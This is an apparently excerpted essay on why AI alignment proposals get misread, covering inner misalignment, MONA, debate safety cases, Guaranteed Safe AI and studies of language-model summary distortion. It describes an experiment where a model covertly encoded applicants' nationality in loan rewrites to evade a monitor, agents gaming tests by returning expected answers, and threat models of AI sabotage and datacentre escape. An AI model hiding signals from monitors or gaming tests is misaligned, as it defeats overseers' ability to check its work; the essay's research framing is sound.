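The best-known example in alignment writing is probably the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that values only the number of paperclips and destroys humanity while making more of them. By April 2023, editors of LessWrong's wiki had renamed its entry. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, GreaterWrong's copy of the entry, explains that they did so because many people had taken the story to be about humans who gave an AI the wrong goal by telling it to manufacture paperclips. Yudkowsky has since said he meant that people gave the AI some other goal, but its internal processes settled on one that looks completely arbitrary to humans.

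Alignment researchers call the first kind of failure outer misalignment and the second inner misalignment, though they use "inner" more narrowly than Kulveit would like. *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment* explains them with John, who gives requests to an AI called Mary. In outer misalignment, John fails to ask for what he meant to. In inner misalignment, Mary doesn't care what he asked for, so he gets mountains of paperclips whether he requests ten paperclips or a holiday in Bali.

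The original story doesn't distinguish the two failures, because both end with a universe full of paperclips. An earlier version of the entry, Alignment Forum's *Paperclip Maximizer*, said paperclips made a good illustration because nobody was likely to build such an AI and the goal carried little emotional weight. Its description of the AI didn't say how the AI got that goal, so readers had to guess. Paperclips are a product that people order and factories make, so the natural guess is that someone told the AI to make them. Hardly anyone would ask for microscopic squiggles, so the new name makes that guess less likely.

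The factory version may not have begun as a misreading. The revised entry first stated as fact that the intended lesson was inner misalignment, and an editor later changed this to what Yudkowsky says he intended. Editors also first traced the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2003, then to conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and finally to a mailing list post by Yudkowsky. If Bostrom helped to invent or spread the example, Yudkowsky's intention may not settle what it was originally about.

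For some purposes the difference hardly matters. Yudkowsky's separate entry, *Paperclip maximizer*, uses the old name to show that such an agent would refuse to change its own goal and would seek matter and energy to make paperclips. Both points hold however the agent acquired the goal. But a reader who thinks the story is about a careless order may conclude that developers only need to word their orders carefully. Careful wording wouldn't help if training gave the AI a goal that nobody had asked for.

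Renaming the entry caused some confusion too. One commenter on GreaterWrong objected that the two names now stand for different ideas, because the paperclip maximizer, as people usually understand it, isn't an example of a squiggle maximizer. Another agreed, defended the factory story as a good way to introduce the subject to beginners, and asked why an AI should be more likely to make molecular squiggles than paperclips or anything else, a question that the old name had never raised. The factory version remains in use outside the wiki. *Let's make paperclips!*, by the computer scientist Venkat Arun, introduces it as a famous thought experiment about poorly specified AI.

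A sentence about the cause would have let readers of the original example tell the intended idea from the familiar one. The sentence could have been "Developers train an AI to run hospitals, but training leaves it with a strange goal that tiny paperclip-shaped molecules happen to satisfy best." Here the developers asked for something sensible, so a reader can't blame the instruction.

People could misread the rejected deletion, as they did the paperclips, if they remember only its most striking part. "An AI deletes your backups even though it knows you'll object" is a better story than the forecast log, and it leaves out the agent's training. A duller action, such as closing an unused account, would give people less to retell. The author could also ask test readers to describe the example a day later, and rewrite it if they remember the lost files but not what the developers did with the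 verdict.

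## What do stated assumptions and threat models add?

A worked example shows what a proposal does in one case, but readers also need to know which problems the author claims to solve. If the author doesn't say, many will assume the proposal is meant to solve the same problems as the nearest older idea. The author can prevent this with a threat model, a statement of which failures or adversaries the proposal should handle and under what conditions.

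Threat models matter most when two proposals use nearly the same mechanism. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind training method in which an overseer rates an agent's actions and training makes highly rated actions more likely. A 2025 proposal by Liang and colleagues also trains an AI on people's ratings, but it is meant to reduce sycophancy, so raters see a simulation of what the AI's actions lead to. The method in *MONA* is meant to stop agents from learning harmful plans that take several steps. Its overseers must not base ratings on outcomes, because an agent could then learn to stage outcomes that only look good.

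A critic might object that agents will stage good-looking outcomes, which is a serious problem for the proposal by Liang and colleagues, but MONA's design rules out the ratings that would reward such staging. Another objection is that raters like flattery. MONA doesn't solve that problem, as its introduction acknowledges, while Liang and colleagues address it directly. A reader who thinks of both proposals as "training on approval" is likely to raise both objections to each.

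### What MONA leaves out

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action a in situation s that maximizes

r(s, a) + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the later rewards with the overseer's approval:

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

Here approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but training encourages only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer.

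In one experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, which gave the model an incentive to convey it covertly. With ordinary reinforcement learning, but not with MONA, the model learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others and to use the tone to decide.

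Farquhar and colleagues then broke one of their own assumptions. They let a second, fixed model make the loan decision and used its success as the approval rating. This made approval depend on outcomes, and the hidden signals came back. A critic can learn much more from this experiment than from a sentence about "suitable approval", because it shows which change ruins the method.

Farquhar and colleagues also exclude harmful tricks that take a single step from their threat model. In a coding experiment, for example, an agent could still write a program that merely returns the answers the tests expect. MONA removes a training incentive but doesn't guarantee good behaviour, and it may reduce performance because the agent won't learn effective plans that no overseer understands. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, so a critic who objects that it would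 have made those systems less useful for little benefit agrees with them.

### A statement for the forecast log

A usable statement of assumptions and threat model covers how capable the AI is, what it may be trying to do, what its overseers can see, which failures are out of scope, and which assumption would make the proposal fail if it were false. Writing one for the forecast log requires first deciding what the forecasts are for, which a test reader has already asked. Suppose the company uses them as an early warning. If a day's forecasts are unusually low, staff suspend the agent's permission to take irreversible actions without waiting a week for the verdicts.

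| Question | Forecast log |
|---|---|
| How capable is the agent? | It can do a skilled employee's computer work, but can't alter the forecasts, the verdicts or its own training |
| What may it be trying to do? | Finish its tasks, sometimes carelessly, but not deceive the overseers |
| What can the overseers see? | The action and a week of its effects, but not the forecast |
| What is out of scope? | Deliberate deception, harm from reversible actions, and using the forecasts to choose between actions |
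| Which assumption is essential? | Overseers recognize most harmful actions within a week |

The last assumption is essential. If overseers recognize 90% of one type of harmful deletion, an accurate forecaster will give such deletions about a 10% chance of approval, and staff will get their warning. If overseers recognize only 20%, the accurate forecast is an 80% chance of approval, and nobody will notice anything wrong.

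The work on MONA gives another reason not to use the forecasts to choose between actions. Farquhar and colleagues discuss an overseer who asks a prediction market how useful an action will be. In the loan task, traders might spot the hidden nationality signal and correctly predict a high reward, without anyone telling the overseer that the signal is a trick. The forecasting model could likewise learn that a certain wording in the agent's reports wins approval. Its forecasts would be accurate, but a company that picked the actions with the best forecasts would favor actions whose reports used that wording.

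### An argument with its gaps marked

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for the UK AI Security Institute. In debate, two AI systems argue over an answer, a human judges, and training rewards them accordingly. The sketch imagines a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside an offline datacentre, which the company resets after each job. Its argument has four main claims:

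| Claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Training has taught the system to debate about as well as it can | The system didn't avoid good strategies to keep training from reinforcing them |
| A system that debates this well mostly gives correct answers | Nobody can win with a false argument whose flaw is too hard to find, and human judges are reliable enough |
| It makes few errors in use | The company keeps training it during use |
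| A few errors can't cause unacceptable harm | The setting is low-stakes, so serious harm takes many bad actions |

Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to guarantee the first dependency, and they leave some of the evidence boxes in their diagram blank. They conclude that nobody could make a strong safety argument this way with current techniques. They also list three ways the agent could do harm (sabotaging research, sending out malicious code and escaping from the datacentre), but their argument covers only sabotage.

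As an invented example of the last claim, suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in one job and 0.1% of them are bad. That is ten bad actions on average, so the argument holds only if sabotage takes many more than ten. "One bad action could be catastrophic" isn't an objection to the sketch, because Buhl and colleagues agree that their last two claims fail in a high-stakes setting. A better objection is that AI research isn't low-stakes, because an agent could mislead researchers slightly in paper after paper. The sketch lists this possibility among the things that could defeat it.

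When some assumptions fail, a proposal becomes less useful but no less safe. The debate method that Buhl and colleagues have in mind assumes that small changes in the judged probabilities won't change the final answer. For questions where this is false, the method returns no answer, which is unhelpful but harmless. The forecast log similarly assumes that the forecaster isn't too pessimistic. If it is, staff will suspend the agent unnecessarily. Authors should mark these assumptions, or critics may mistake a loss of usefulness for a safety problem.

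Buhl and colleagues also admit that it is debatable whether their argument belongs to alignment or to control, which aims to limit the harm an AI can do even if it is misaligned. They rely mainly on training, as alignment proposals do, but assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible, as control proposals do. The four claims let readers judge the argument without settling which label fits.

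A statement can also go out of date. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases for justifying a system after developers have built it, whereas established safety-critical industries use safety cases to manage hazards throughout a system's life. If the company in the forecast log installs a more capable agent, the author's answer about capability may become false even though the mechanism hasn't changed.

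### Training stories

*How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?*, a 2021 post by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, proposes that authors describe their plans as training stories. According to a reader's notes on the post, a training story has a training goal and a training rationale. The goal describes how the finished model should work inside and why any such model would be safe and useful. The rationale explains which constraints training puts on the model and why training should produce the intended model rather than another that satisfies the same constraints.

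In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Hubinger had earlier assessed proposals by fixed criteria, including whether the training objective was good and whether the model would adopt it. These criteria didn't suit every proposal. Microscope AI, for example, is a plan to train a model that only predicts, then study the model's internals to learn what it has discovered. Asking whether its objective would be good for an agent to pursue mistakes it for a plan to build an agent. The note-taker thought the training-story version was better for evaluating Microscope AI on its own terms.

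The forecasting model illustrates the format. The goal is a model that estimates approval from the details of an action and has no other aim, and the constraint is that its forecasts must match past verdicts. A model that aimed to influence the overseers could also satisfy that constraint, so the author needs a reason to expect the harmless one. Part of the reason is that a forecast can't influence the overseers if they never see it.

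*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) explains why stating assumptions matters. A language model trained to predict text might be a loose collection of rules of thumb, a predictive model of the world or a deceptive agent seeking power. Developers who knew only that it was trained on prediction couldn't safely use it for anything, because it might do anything in a new situation.

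Bengio and colleagues give their reason for expecting a harmless predictor as a bound:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of predictors that do about equally well on the training objective, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that R and C should both be small, and state the requirement under which the bound holds. A critic who thinks predictors tend to turn into agents can now say which of the two is too large, or why the requirement fails.

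If an author doesn't supply a training story, readers have to invent one. *Evaluating OpenAI's alignment plans using training stories* does this for OpenAI's plan to build an AI that does alignment research, and warns that the real story might differ. The biggest gap it finds is in the goal, because OpenAI had described what the system should do but not how it would work inside. It concedes that this criticism might be harsh, since such an AI is supposed to help answer questions that people can't answer yet.

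A full training story doesn't prevent misclassification either. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Alex Turner used the format to describe training an AI that would make lots of diamonds, as a test case simpler than human values. A critic who admired the story's concreteness still called the AI a diamond maximizer. Turner later added a note that the story was not meant to produce one, and that he thought the difference was important.

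Another reader quoted a sentence about training examples and said it had a fatal flaw, which was assuming that the people labelling the examples would make no mistakes. Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, replied that this assumption wasn't crucial to his argument. The sentence now has "strongly distinguish" where the reader had quoted "perfectly classify". The detailed story had helped the reader object to a specific assumption, but it hadn't shown which details the argument depended on. Turner also invited readers to link to any known flaw that would doom the plan. He suggested that if there was none, the familiar objections might apply only to the older way of framing the problem.

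### The record in machine-learning security

Researchers who defend image classifiers have dealt with a similar problem for longer. An attacker can often make a classifier fail by changing an image so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Many papers proposed defences, and other researchers soon broke most of them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore asks every author to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Its main reason is that a claim of robustness without a threat model is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

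A researcher might claim that a defence resists any change whose L₂ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels, is at most 1.5. If a critic fools the defence with a change inside that limit, it is broken. If the critic measures changes in another way and finds an attack outside the limit, Carlini and colleagues consider this useful research but "not a break of the defense". Alignment critics could borrow this distinction. If a critic shows that the forecast log misses deliberate deception, that is a reason to doubt the log's value, but it doesn't refute the author's claim.

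Authors can abuse this protection by choosing a threat model so narrow that it excludes every interesting attack. Carlini and colleagues reject defences that work only if the attacker doesn't know about them, and ask authors who write about security to describe a realistic attacker. The forecast log's author should expect similar pressure, since many alignment researchers worry most about deception. The comparison with security is limited, though, because researchers can measure how much an image has changed but can't yet reliably measure what an AI is trying to do.

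Authors can also fill in a checklist without supplying the required information. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) includes answers to Carlini and colleagues' checklist. Under "State a precise threat model", it mostly lists components that the defence doesn't have, such as a detector or a denoiser, and doesn't give the attacker's goals or capabilities. An audit that only counted completed checklists would record this one as a success. Carlini and colleagues had warned against following their list blindly.

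Each item is on the list because it would have exposed several known faulty evaluations. This is evidence that the list helps catch bad evaluations, but not that readers understand a paper better when it states a threat model. Testing that would require giving one group of readers the paper with the statement and another group the paper without it, then asking both what the paper claims.

### What readers assume when the author is silent

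Psychologists have proposed a similar statement for experiments. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017) argue in *Constraints on Generality (COG)* that few papers identify the population their findings apply to, so readers have to assume the broadest one possible. They want every empirical paper to identify and justify its limits. A follow-up, *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* (2018), adds that stating the limits in advance prevents later arguments over whether a new study repeated the old one.

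This argument concerns how readers behave and doesn't measure what they understand. Listing conditions also makes omissions riskier. Under the definition in FORRT's *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, any condition the authors don't list is one they assume doesn't matter. If the forecast log's author lists several conditions but leaves out the one that overseers must not see the forecasts, readers could reasonably conclude that whether overseers see them makes no difference.

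An author who takes stating assumptions seriously may produce a long list that nobody reads, in which the essential assumption is hard to find among the trivial ones. The note-taker on Hubinger's post similarly worried that if training stories were required, researchers would come to see them as a hassle and stop paying attention even when they were important.

Buhl and colleagues name their key assumptions in the introduction and leave the full diagram for an appendix. The forecast log proposal can do the same by leaving its table for later and putting one sentence near the start: "The forecast log warns a company about careless irreversible actions, and it fails if overseers cannot recognize the harm within a week." To check whether test readers understood the sentence, the writer can ask them what the forecasts would look like if the overseers missed most of the harm. Readers who expect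 low forecasts think the model predicts harm, when it predicts approval.

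## What survives when other people or AI models summarise the proposal?

Test readers read the draft itself, but many other people will know the forecast log only from a critic's paragraph, a news story or an AI-written summary. A careful sentence on the second page helps them only if the summary keeps it.

Conditions, scope limits and denials are easy to cut because what remains still reads like a complete description. "A model learns to predict whether people will approve of what an AI does" is true of both the forecast log and RLHF. Checking a summary for errors won't reveal this problem, because an omission doesn't contradict the original. *SciZoom* (2026), a benchmark built from machine-learning papers, reports that models' very short summaries contradicted the longer abstract less than 0.4% of the time.

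*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) lists what changes when AI models rewrite scientific text. Some rewrites dropped numbers, names of methods or a parenthetical everyday illustration. Others lost a cautious word such as "weakly", or ended with a claim of significance that the original never made. Drexler described human readers losing similar qualifiers as an idea spreads. Statements about what a proposal doesn't do are probably even more likely to be lost, since a summary of what it does has no obvious place for them.

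### A trial with press releases

The best evidence on what survives a summary comes from health news. For *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), nine UK press offices sent Adams, Challenger and colleagues 312 press releases shortly before publication. Nearly three quarters described observational studies, which might show that wine drinkers get more cancer but not that wine causes it.

The researchers randomly assigned each press release to one of four groups. For one group, they suggested headlines and main claims that matched the evidence, so that an observational study would support "drinking wine may increase cancer risk" but not "drinking wine increases cancer risk". For another, they suggested an explicit statement about causes, such as that an observational study could not show that wine was responsible. A third group received both kinds of suggestion, and the control group received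 only a harmless synonym change. The press offices could refuse the suggestions. Two researchers who didn't know which release belonged to which group then coded 2,257 news items.

| What the news contained | Researchers made suggestions / did not | Release had the feature / did not |
|---|---|---|
| A headline that matched the evidence | 56% / 52% | 60% / 32% |
| A main claim that matched the evidence | 62% / 60% | 67% / 39% |
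| A statement about whether the study could show causes | 15% / 10% | 20% / under 1% |

In the middle column, which keeps the random groups, only the difference in headlines is statistically significant. That difference came mainly from the releases that received both kinds of suggestion. The groups had little chance to differ more, because many press offices already wrote cautiously and others rejected the suggestions. Among releases about observational studies, 91% of main claims were cautious with the intervention and 82% without it.

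The last column compares releases by what they actually contained. The differences there are much larger, but this comparison is not randomised, so something else about the careful releases could explain them. Adams and colleagues point out that journalists do read press releases, which makes a direct influence plausible. It is reasonable to believe that the wording mattered, but the trial is weaker evidence for this than "randomised" suggests.

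About two thirds of stories worded the main claim suitably when the release did, while only a fifth repeated a separate statement about causes. But 39% of stories worded the main claim suitably even when the release didn't, so careful wording in the release went with a rise of 28 percentage points, compared with about 20 for a separate statement. An alignment author should expect less help from journalists, who might write "may" out of habit but wouldn't guess that the developers never train the agent on the verdicts.

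More cautious claims didn't seem to reduce coverage. In the randomised groups, 55% of releases got into the news whether or not the researchers had suggested more careful claims. When the researchers suggested explicit statements, 53% of releases got into the news, compared with 56% when they didn't, which was not a significant difference. When they compared releases by content, 66% of those with an explicit statement got coverage, compared with 52% of those without. This is some reassurance for authors who worry that a precise title will put people off, although news editors choosing health stories are a different audience from alignment researchers choosing what to read.

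### What language models do to a finding

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the scientific texts they summarised. It counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people or things without saying how many, put a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action. One abstract reported that a weekly diabetes drug had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks among young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for these patients, leaving out the placebo, the doses and the 26 weeks.

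Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of the same abstracts contained one, after a plain request for a summary and after a request that also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

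Asking for accuracy made most models' summaries worse. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, but that doesn't mean they were faithful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 broad conclusions where the abstracts had 20, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Some of the changes that Peters and Chin-Yee counted are also small, such as turning "lowered" into "lowers", which distorts a finding less than leaving out the placebo.

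They also compared models with people, using 100 medical articles that experts had already summarised for other doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

News coverage of the study also dropped some of its conditions. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than experts to oversimplify, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries. But the comparison with experts covered only 600 AI summaries, none of them by Llama. It also found that the models' odds of drawing a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high as the experts', which does not make them five times as likely to draw one. If half of the experts' summaries had contained a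 broad conclusion, for example, those odds would mean that 83% of the models' summaries did. The mistake began in the paper's abstract, which says "nearly five times more likely".

Peters's university made a different change by describing broader conclusions as inaccurate. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* says the models produced inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of cases, but Peters and Chin-Yee had counted conclusions that were broader than those in the original text, without judging whether the evidence supported them.

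All ten models date from early 2025 or before. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a related question, whether a rewrite sounds as certain as the original. The researchers asked models to rewrite single scientific findings as if for *The New York Times*, and had another model judge which version sounded more certain. GPT-5.4 changed how certain 46% of the findings sounded, Claude Opus 4.7 changed 56% and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed 70%. Gemini mostly made findings sound more certain, but GPT-5.4 lowered their apparent certainty about twice as often as it raised it. The judging model agreed with the average human rating better than a typical person did, although people agreed only weakly with one another.

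Newer models therefore still change what they summarise, but not always by exaggerating. Instructions help only partly. When Belem and colleagues told models to preserve meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original certainty, the share of changed news rewrites fell from 64% to 42%. Peters and Chin-Yee got far fewer broad conclusions when they made a model's output as predictable as possible, but Belem and colleagues got more distortion that way. An author can't control the prompts or settings other people use, so the text has to keep its meaning under ordinary ones.

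A summary of a summary may distort the proposal further. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own output five times. Most of the change to scientific findings came in the first round, but with radiology reports, the share of sentences that Claude Haiku 4.5 made more certain rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five.

Sometimes the author drops the condition before anyone else summarises the work. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used a model to rate how strongly each of about 14,000 articles stated its main result. In six of the eight journals, the claims were weaker in the discussion than in the abstract. A model that can read only the abstract, perhaps because the article is behind a paywall, misses the more cautious version. AI researchers do this too. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5%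 of abstracts of papers evaluating AI generalise from particular models to AI as a whole.

### When the reviewer is a model

People also use models to judge whether a proposal is new, which is close to judging whether it is "just RLHF". *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that a classifier labelled 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, as AI-generated.

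In *NovBench*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took the sentences in 1,684 papers that described what was new and asked models to assess the novelty. They looked closely at two of the stronger models and found that almost all of the praise came straight from the papers' stated methods and contributions. Even the best model covered only about 27% of the points that human reviewers had made about novelty. This suggests that a model will repeat a difference stated in the introduction, but not that it has checked whether the difference is real or important.

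When Wu and colleagues also gave the models related work to read, most models' assessments matched the authors' description less well, perhaps because the retrieved material distracted the models. Assessments of the forecast log could suffer in the same way if a search returns many papers on RLHF, although nobody has tested this.

A model's judgement that a proposal is highly original is also weak evidence that experts will see how it differs from RLHF. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, asked models to write research questions from the background literature of published papers. AI judges rated these questions as more novel than the ones the papers' authors had pursued, but human experts preferred the authors' questions and found many of the models' questions narrow.

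AI reviewers can still be useful critics. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, against 48.2% for each paper's best human reviewer. But the AI reviewers often lacked knowledge of a subfield's conventions and lost track of material in long papers, so they could easily miss a distinction the author makes late in the text. Different AI reviewers also raised the same criticism 21% of the time, compared with 3% for different human reviewers. If three AI reviews all call a proposal RLHF, their agreement may therefore reflect little more than a shared misreading.

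### A summary that can lose half its words

An author can put the decisive difference in the title or first sentence, where even someone who reads only the abstract will see it. The trial by Adams and colleagues comes closest to testing this. News headlines tended to follow the press release's wording, even though the sub-editors who usually write them don't work directly from the release. But the trial changed words such as "may", and didn't test whether a technical difference in a title would reach readers.

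The author can also build the condition into the main claim, so that nobody can repeat the claim without it. The press-release figures support this too, with the same reservation about the lost randomisation. Compare two short descriptions of the forecast log. The first keeps the condition separate:

"The forecast log uses a model trained on human verdicts to oversee an AI agent. The developers do not train the agent on these verdicts, so this is not RLHF."

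A critic with room for one sentence will probably keep the first, which readers could take for a description of RLHF. The second description puts everything in one sentence:

"The forecast log is a warning system for companies that use AI agents. A forecaster learns from human verdicts which irreversible actions overseers are likely to reject. Unlike in RLHF, the agent does not learn from the verdicts."

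People will shorten this too, so the order matters. If they keep only the first few words, they still have "a warning system", which few readers would expect to train the agent it watches. If they keep the middle, they still have a forecaster that learns and is separate from the agent. The comparison with RLHF comes last because people are most likely to cut it. "Warning system" may suggest that the model detects harm, so the author should add a second sentence stating the essential assumption about the overseers, and accept that many summaries will omit it.

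Authors can publish such a description separately, as a short summary for others to quote. Journalists rely heavily on press releases, which are summaries of this kind, so any exaggeration in the summary can spread. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* notes that many of the exaggerations in health news are already in the press release, and its authors believe most are unintentional. Adams and colleagues compared differently worded releases but had no group without a release, so their trial can't show whether supplying a summary is better than leaving people to write their own. A hostile critic may ignore the author's summary, but readers can still compare it with the critic's version.

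Sometimes a reader writes a better summary than the author, and the author can endorse it. None of these studies tested the effect of endorsement, and the alignment examples are only anecdotes, such as Harms's praise for a reader's rewrite of CAST. A reader's summary has the advantage of using words that made sense to at least one outsider. But it may contain mistakes, and endorsing it makes them look official. Barnett called one commenter's summary of his post reasonably accurate, which leaves people to guess which part wasn't. An author helps readers more by correcting the summary, confirming the corrected version, and linking to it from the top of the proposal, since few people will find an endorsement deep in a comment thread.

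Any summary the author uses needs its own test. The author can ask a colleague and a language model each to cut the proposal to fifty words, then give only the summary to someone who knows RLHF but has never seen the draft. That reader answers the question about the fifty rejected deletions. If the answer is wrong, the summary left out what distinguishes the proposal, and the author can check which words were cut.

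## Can a clarification undo a misreading that has already spread?

By the time an author notices a misleading summary spreading, critics may already have dismissed the proposal because of it. The author can still publish a clarification, and experiments suggest that corrections usually reduce readers' misunderstanding without eliminating it. Getting people to read the correction is a bigger problem, since someone who has dismissed the forecast log as RLHF has little reason to look for its author's reply.

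### What "guaranteed" seemed to promise

Guaranteed Safe AI (GSAI) is a family of proposals for using a powerful AI system without letting it act on the world directly. Developers put a check with three components between the system and the world. A world model predicts what each output would cause, and a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks whether, according to the world model, the output meets the specification. On an electrical grid, for example, the specification might forbid overloaded lines, and the verifier would let through only switching plans it could show to be safe enough.

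The 2024 position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* set out an approach to AI safety. One critic, Andrew Dickson, objected that its advocates believed in "strong proofs that can effectively guarantee failure rates of 0%" for complex AI systems in the physical world. He would have found rough estimates of failure rates much more reasonable.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), by Nora Ammann, a co-author of the position paper, answers the 0% charge by arguing that guarantees come in degrees. A proof may establish that two subsystems will never run at the same time, or it may only put an upper limit on a probability, such as a chance of at most 1% that a subsystem gets hotter than 15°C. A weaker proof may establish only that an estimate would approach the right answer if the computation ran for long enough, which leaves the error in the current estimate unknown.

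A guarantee also holds only relative to the world model. Ammann admits that no model matches the world perfectly, but argues that a model can leave a lot out as long as everything in it is true. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 isn't exact, but it may be enough for the verifier.

Some invented numbers show what this means for the 0% charge. Suppose the verifier proves that a plan has at most a 1% chance of causing harm if the world model is sound, and engineers think there is a 5% chance that the model isn't sound. In the worst case, an unsound model always leads to harm, so the overall chance of harm is at most

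0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0595

or about 6%. A critic who thinks that GSAI promises 0% has misread the proposal. A critic who thinks that engineers will never get the 5% that low for anything as complicated as a city has understood it and disagrees.

Ammann puts some of the critiques down to misunderstanding and calls many of the others pretty reasonable. The main ones divide roughly as follows:

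| Critique | Ammann's answer | Kind of critique |
|---|---|---|
| GSAI promises a failure rate of 0% | A guarantee can be a limit on a probability | Misunderstanding |
| Nobody can prove anything about the weights of a large AI model | Largely true, but the proofs are about the world model | Misunderstanding |
| GSAI won't give a highly advanced AI good goals | It is meant to contain such an AI, not to change its goals | Misunderstanding |
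| Nobody can model physical systems well enough | Cautious models, with monitoring as a backup, may be enough | Disagreement |
| AI won't make the modelling easier soon enough | AI tools for writing formal models are already appearing | Disagreement |

Nobody in the comments repeated the charge that GSAI promises a failure rate of 0%, but the disagreements continued. The first commenter, whom others call Zac, was presumably Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whose talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* was one of the critiques Ammann had answered. He had attended the workshop where researchers drafted the position paper and had been offered co-authorship, so he knew the proposal well. He called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this cautious kind were feasible, and said he would love to see a demonstration.

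He also approved of monitoring the system in use, but said it would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee. That is true of a guarantee in the everyday sense, but a guarantee in Ammann's sense still needs monitoring for the times when the world doesn't match the model, which is the 5% in the example above. The commenter may have understood this and been criticizing the choice of word.

The word "guaranteed" also divided the proposal's supporters. One commenter who works on GSAI thought of it as "swiss cheese", meaning one of several imperfect layers of protection whose holes are in different places. The commenter said that if others agreed, the name was a misnomer, because "guarantee" doesn't suggest anything with holes in it. Another replied that GSAI wasn't that kind of approach. A related research programme is called "Safeguarded AI", a name that makes a weaker claim. Ammann's post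 explained "guaranteed" to its readers, but anyone who sees only the name will still take the word in its ordinary sense.

Zac also complained that advocates describe GSAI as suited to narrow, well-understood areas when arguing that it is feasible, and as necessary for AI in general when arguing that it is important. He conceded that these were often different advocates. In the thread, for example, Ammann presented GSAI as one part of a portfolio of safety research, and said that the post didn't speak for all the paper's authors. Another co-author, Steve Omohundro, then wrote that any approach that works against powerful AIs must use formal methods. A critic who attributes the stronger claim to GSAI may therefore have correctly understood a different advocate from the one who replies. Co-authors should agree on what their proposal claims before they publish a clarification.

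The post also raised a new question. Ammann had written that GSAI was meant for AI systems that might be able to exploit human psychology, and a commenter asked how anyone could write a safety specification against that. If the answer was not to build such systems, the commenter wanted Ammann to say so more directly. If it was to limit them to tasks the verifier could check completely, the commenter wanted an estimate of how much economically valuable work that covered. Another reader pieced together a possible answer from a passage about hidden messages. If the verifier proves that a solution is correct and the only one possible, the AI can only give it or decline, so each use conveys at most one bit of information. People would then have to limit how often they used the AI, which the reader noted was "not stated explicitly".

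### A preface after seventeen years

The reviewer of Barnett's post who complained about Yudkowsky's disclaimer was referring to a preface that Yudkowsky added in May 2024 to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay he had written in 2007. The essay describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless the user gets the outcome they specified. The user can also give each outcome its own chance of a reset:

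new chance of an outcome ∝ ordinary chance × (1 − chance of a reset)

If the chance of a reset is 99% for heads and 1% for tails, a fair coin will land on tails 99 times out of 100.

In the story, your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you set the pump to favour outcomes that put her further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. Suppose a rescue by firefighters would normally be 1,000 times as likely as such an explosion, but the pump is 10,000 times as likely to keep the explosion because it throws her further. The explosion is now ten times as likely as the rescue. You could forbid explosions, but then she might fall from a window and break her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

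The preface denies that this story shows Yudkowsky and MIRI once expected it to be very hard to get a superintelligence to understand or predict human values. Yudkowsky writes that the essay is about the algorithmic complexity of those values, roughly the length of their shortest complete description. That complexity matters for what developers have to get an AI to want, but not for what an AI could work out for itself. He adds that the example "is not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all".

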